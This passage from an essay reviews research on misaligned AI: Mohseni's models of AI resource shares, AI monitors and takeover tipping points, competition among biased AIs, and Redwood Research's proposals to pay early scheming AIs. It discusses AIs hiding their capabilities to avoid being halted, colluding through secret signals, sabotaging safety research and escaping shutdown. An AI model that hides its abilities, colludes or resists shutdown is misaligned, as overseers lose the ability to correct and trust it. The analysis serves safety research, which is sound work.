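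$$\frac{\kappa x_h}{\kappa x_h + 0.63}$$

where x_h is the share that restores the old standard of living. If x_h is a tenth, this minimum is 0.61 for κ = 10, 0.94 for κ = 100 and 0.99 for κ = 1,000. The exact figures depend on the units for the two payoffs, but the trend does not. It has the same cause as the last row of the table of small weights. The AI can always use another unit, so humans get one only if their weight outweighs everything the AI could make with it.

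The trend disappears if human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability. With s equal to κ, the minimum stays at 0.61 however capable the AI becomes. Mohseni accepts this, so he makes the requirement for nearly perfect alignment conditional on AI goals being insatiable. He also assumes, rather than derives, that AIs will become more independent and harder to hurt as they improve. If an AI could get everything it wants without touching human resources, humans would keep what they have. That seems unlikely for an AI with open-ended goals, which could outbid people for land and energy.

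Another of Mohseni's results suggests that a merger would make matters worse for humans. Competition between AIs to work with humans raises the human share, though never above 1 − θ, and a merger between those AIs would end that competition.

The second result concerns monitoring. Suppose AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep, and aligned AIs leave a tenth of theirs to humans. Misaligned AIs then spread unless their expected loss from punishment is at least a tenth of their resources. If the monitors are AIs from the same population, misaligned AIs take over once their share of the population passes a tipping point. For example, if the expected loss would be a fifth if all the monitors were honest, the tipping point is half the population. A merger that included the monitors could remove this protection in a single step.

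### Competition between misaligned AIs

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, they show that a user can sometimes get the benefits of a perfectly aligned AI from several misaligned ones, as long as they compete with each other.

Their main assumption turns Harsanyi's theorem around, because it requires the user's own utility to be close to a weighted sum of the AIs' utilities:

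$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i + c - u_{\text{user}}\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for every action and every state of the world, with no negative weights. In their example, a doctor consults AIs from several drug companies. Each AI wants patients to recover but also prefers its own company's drugs. If every company has an AI on the market, these preferences cancel out in the average, which leaves only the patients' interests.

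In the simplest version, each AI commits to a way of answering, and the user picks the one that serves her best. If she is worse off than she would be with an aligned AI, any of the AIs could win her over by behaving as an aligned AI would. In any equilibrium, no AI can gain by changing its behavior alone, so none of them gains by doing this. Her utility is nearly a weighted sum of theirs, so her own gain from the change, which equals her shortfall, is at most 2ε. Two further theorems cover a user who consults all the AIs at once, but they need stronger assumptions about how much she can learn from them.

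The experiments mostly test whether the main assumption is realistic. In one, a language model judged 1,000 ethical scenarios as a stand-in for the user, and rewording its prompt produced 100 imperfect versions of it. The best weighted combination of these versions had about 52 percent less error than the best single version. For predicting people's average film ratings, the reduction was more than 70 percent. A plain average did worse than the best single version on films, so the choice of weights matters.

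Suppose A wants what humans want plus some bias, and B wants what humans want minus the same bias. A successor that weights their utility functions equally is perfectly aligned, although neither A nor B was. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a fifth of the bias remains. But A and B would set the weights by their strength, and they have no reason to choose weights that suit humans. Competition doesn't have this problem, because the theorem holds even if nobody knows the right weights.

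Neither competition nor merging removes a bias that all the AIs share. If the best treatment is no drug, every drug company's AI is biased against it. Similarly, AIs with very different goals might all prefer that humans couldn't shut them down. The theorem also accounts only for what each AI could gain by acting alone, so it doesn't cover AIs that can make binding agreements with one another, which are the ones that could merge. Collina and colleagues call their analysis highly stylized. It assumes that a single user draws the right conclusions from everything she hears, and that the AIs find an equilibrium that may be very hard to compute.

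### Paying AIs to side with humans

Humans could also try to make a deal with AIs before the AIs make one with each other. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes paying misaligned AIs that are too weak to take over. Such an AI expects more capable successors to replace it, and those successors may not share its goals. It could help humans by revealing its misalignment, ending its sabotage of safety research, and disclosing secret signals that AIs use to collude. In return, developers would give money to a foundation that represents the AI's interests. The foundation would hold most of the money until better tools can show whether the AI kept to the deal.

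Redwood Research compares this to a coalition game in which the early AI can side with humans or with a later AI. Suppose that without a deal, the early AI has a 1 percent chance of controlling the future, the later AI has 30 percent and humans have 69 percent. If the early AI helps humans, their chance rises to 90 percent and the later AI's falls to 10. If humans promise the early AI 5 percent of the resources they end up with, it can expect 4.5 percent of the total instead of 1, and humans can expect 85.5 percent instead of 69. Humans also have an advantage over the later AI because it doesn't exist yet and so can't negotiate.

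The early AI has to believe the promise. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that AIs are in a weak position to judge what humans tell them, because humans control so much of what AIs see. If the AI in the example gives only a one-in-five chance that humans will keep the promise, the offer is worth 0.9 percent to it and it refuses. Humans could double the offer and still keep 81 percent, but too generous an offer may make the AI suspicious.

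Risk-averse AIs would be easier to pay. Forethought estimates that about 10 cents a day could be enough to make such an AI cooperate, although there are practical and moral reasons to pay more. Humans can credibly promise sums that small and build a record of paying them. The money also wouldn't do much to help an AI take over.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that trust isn't the only obstacle to these trades. The human negotiators may have no authority to offer what the AI wants, since a company can't commit future generations to give up part of space. A commenter adds that governments would strongly disapprove of companies negotiating with AIs they know to be misaligned. The AI's promises are also hard to check, so the essay favors deals that both sides can complete soon, such as payment for evidence of misalignment that humans can verify at once. It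 may also be morally wrong to demand an AI's help in return for satisfying its wishes if doing so would take very few resources.

Timing may be the hardest part. If AI progress is very fast, there may be little time between AIs that developers can control without a deal and AIs too powerful to accept anything developers could offer. Humans may also not know how powerful an AI is. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt a highly capable AI once they recognized it, and hiding is easy enough, all such AIs will hide their abilities, including aligned ones that value being allowed to continue. A deal that rewards an AI for revealing what it can do would weaken this motive, but only if the AI expects humans to keep the deal rather than shut it down.
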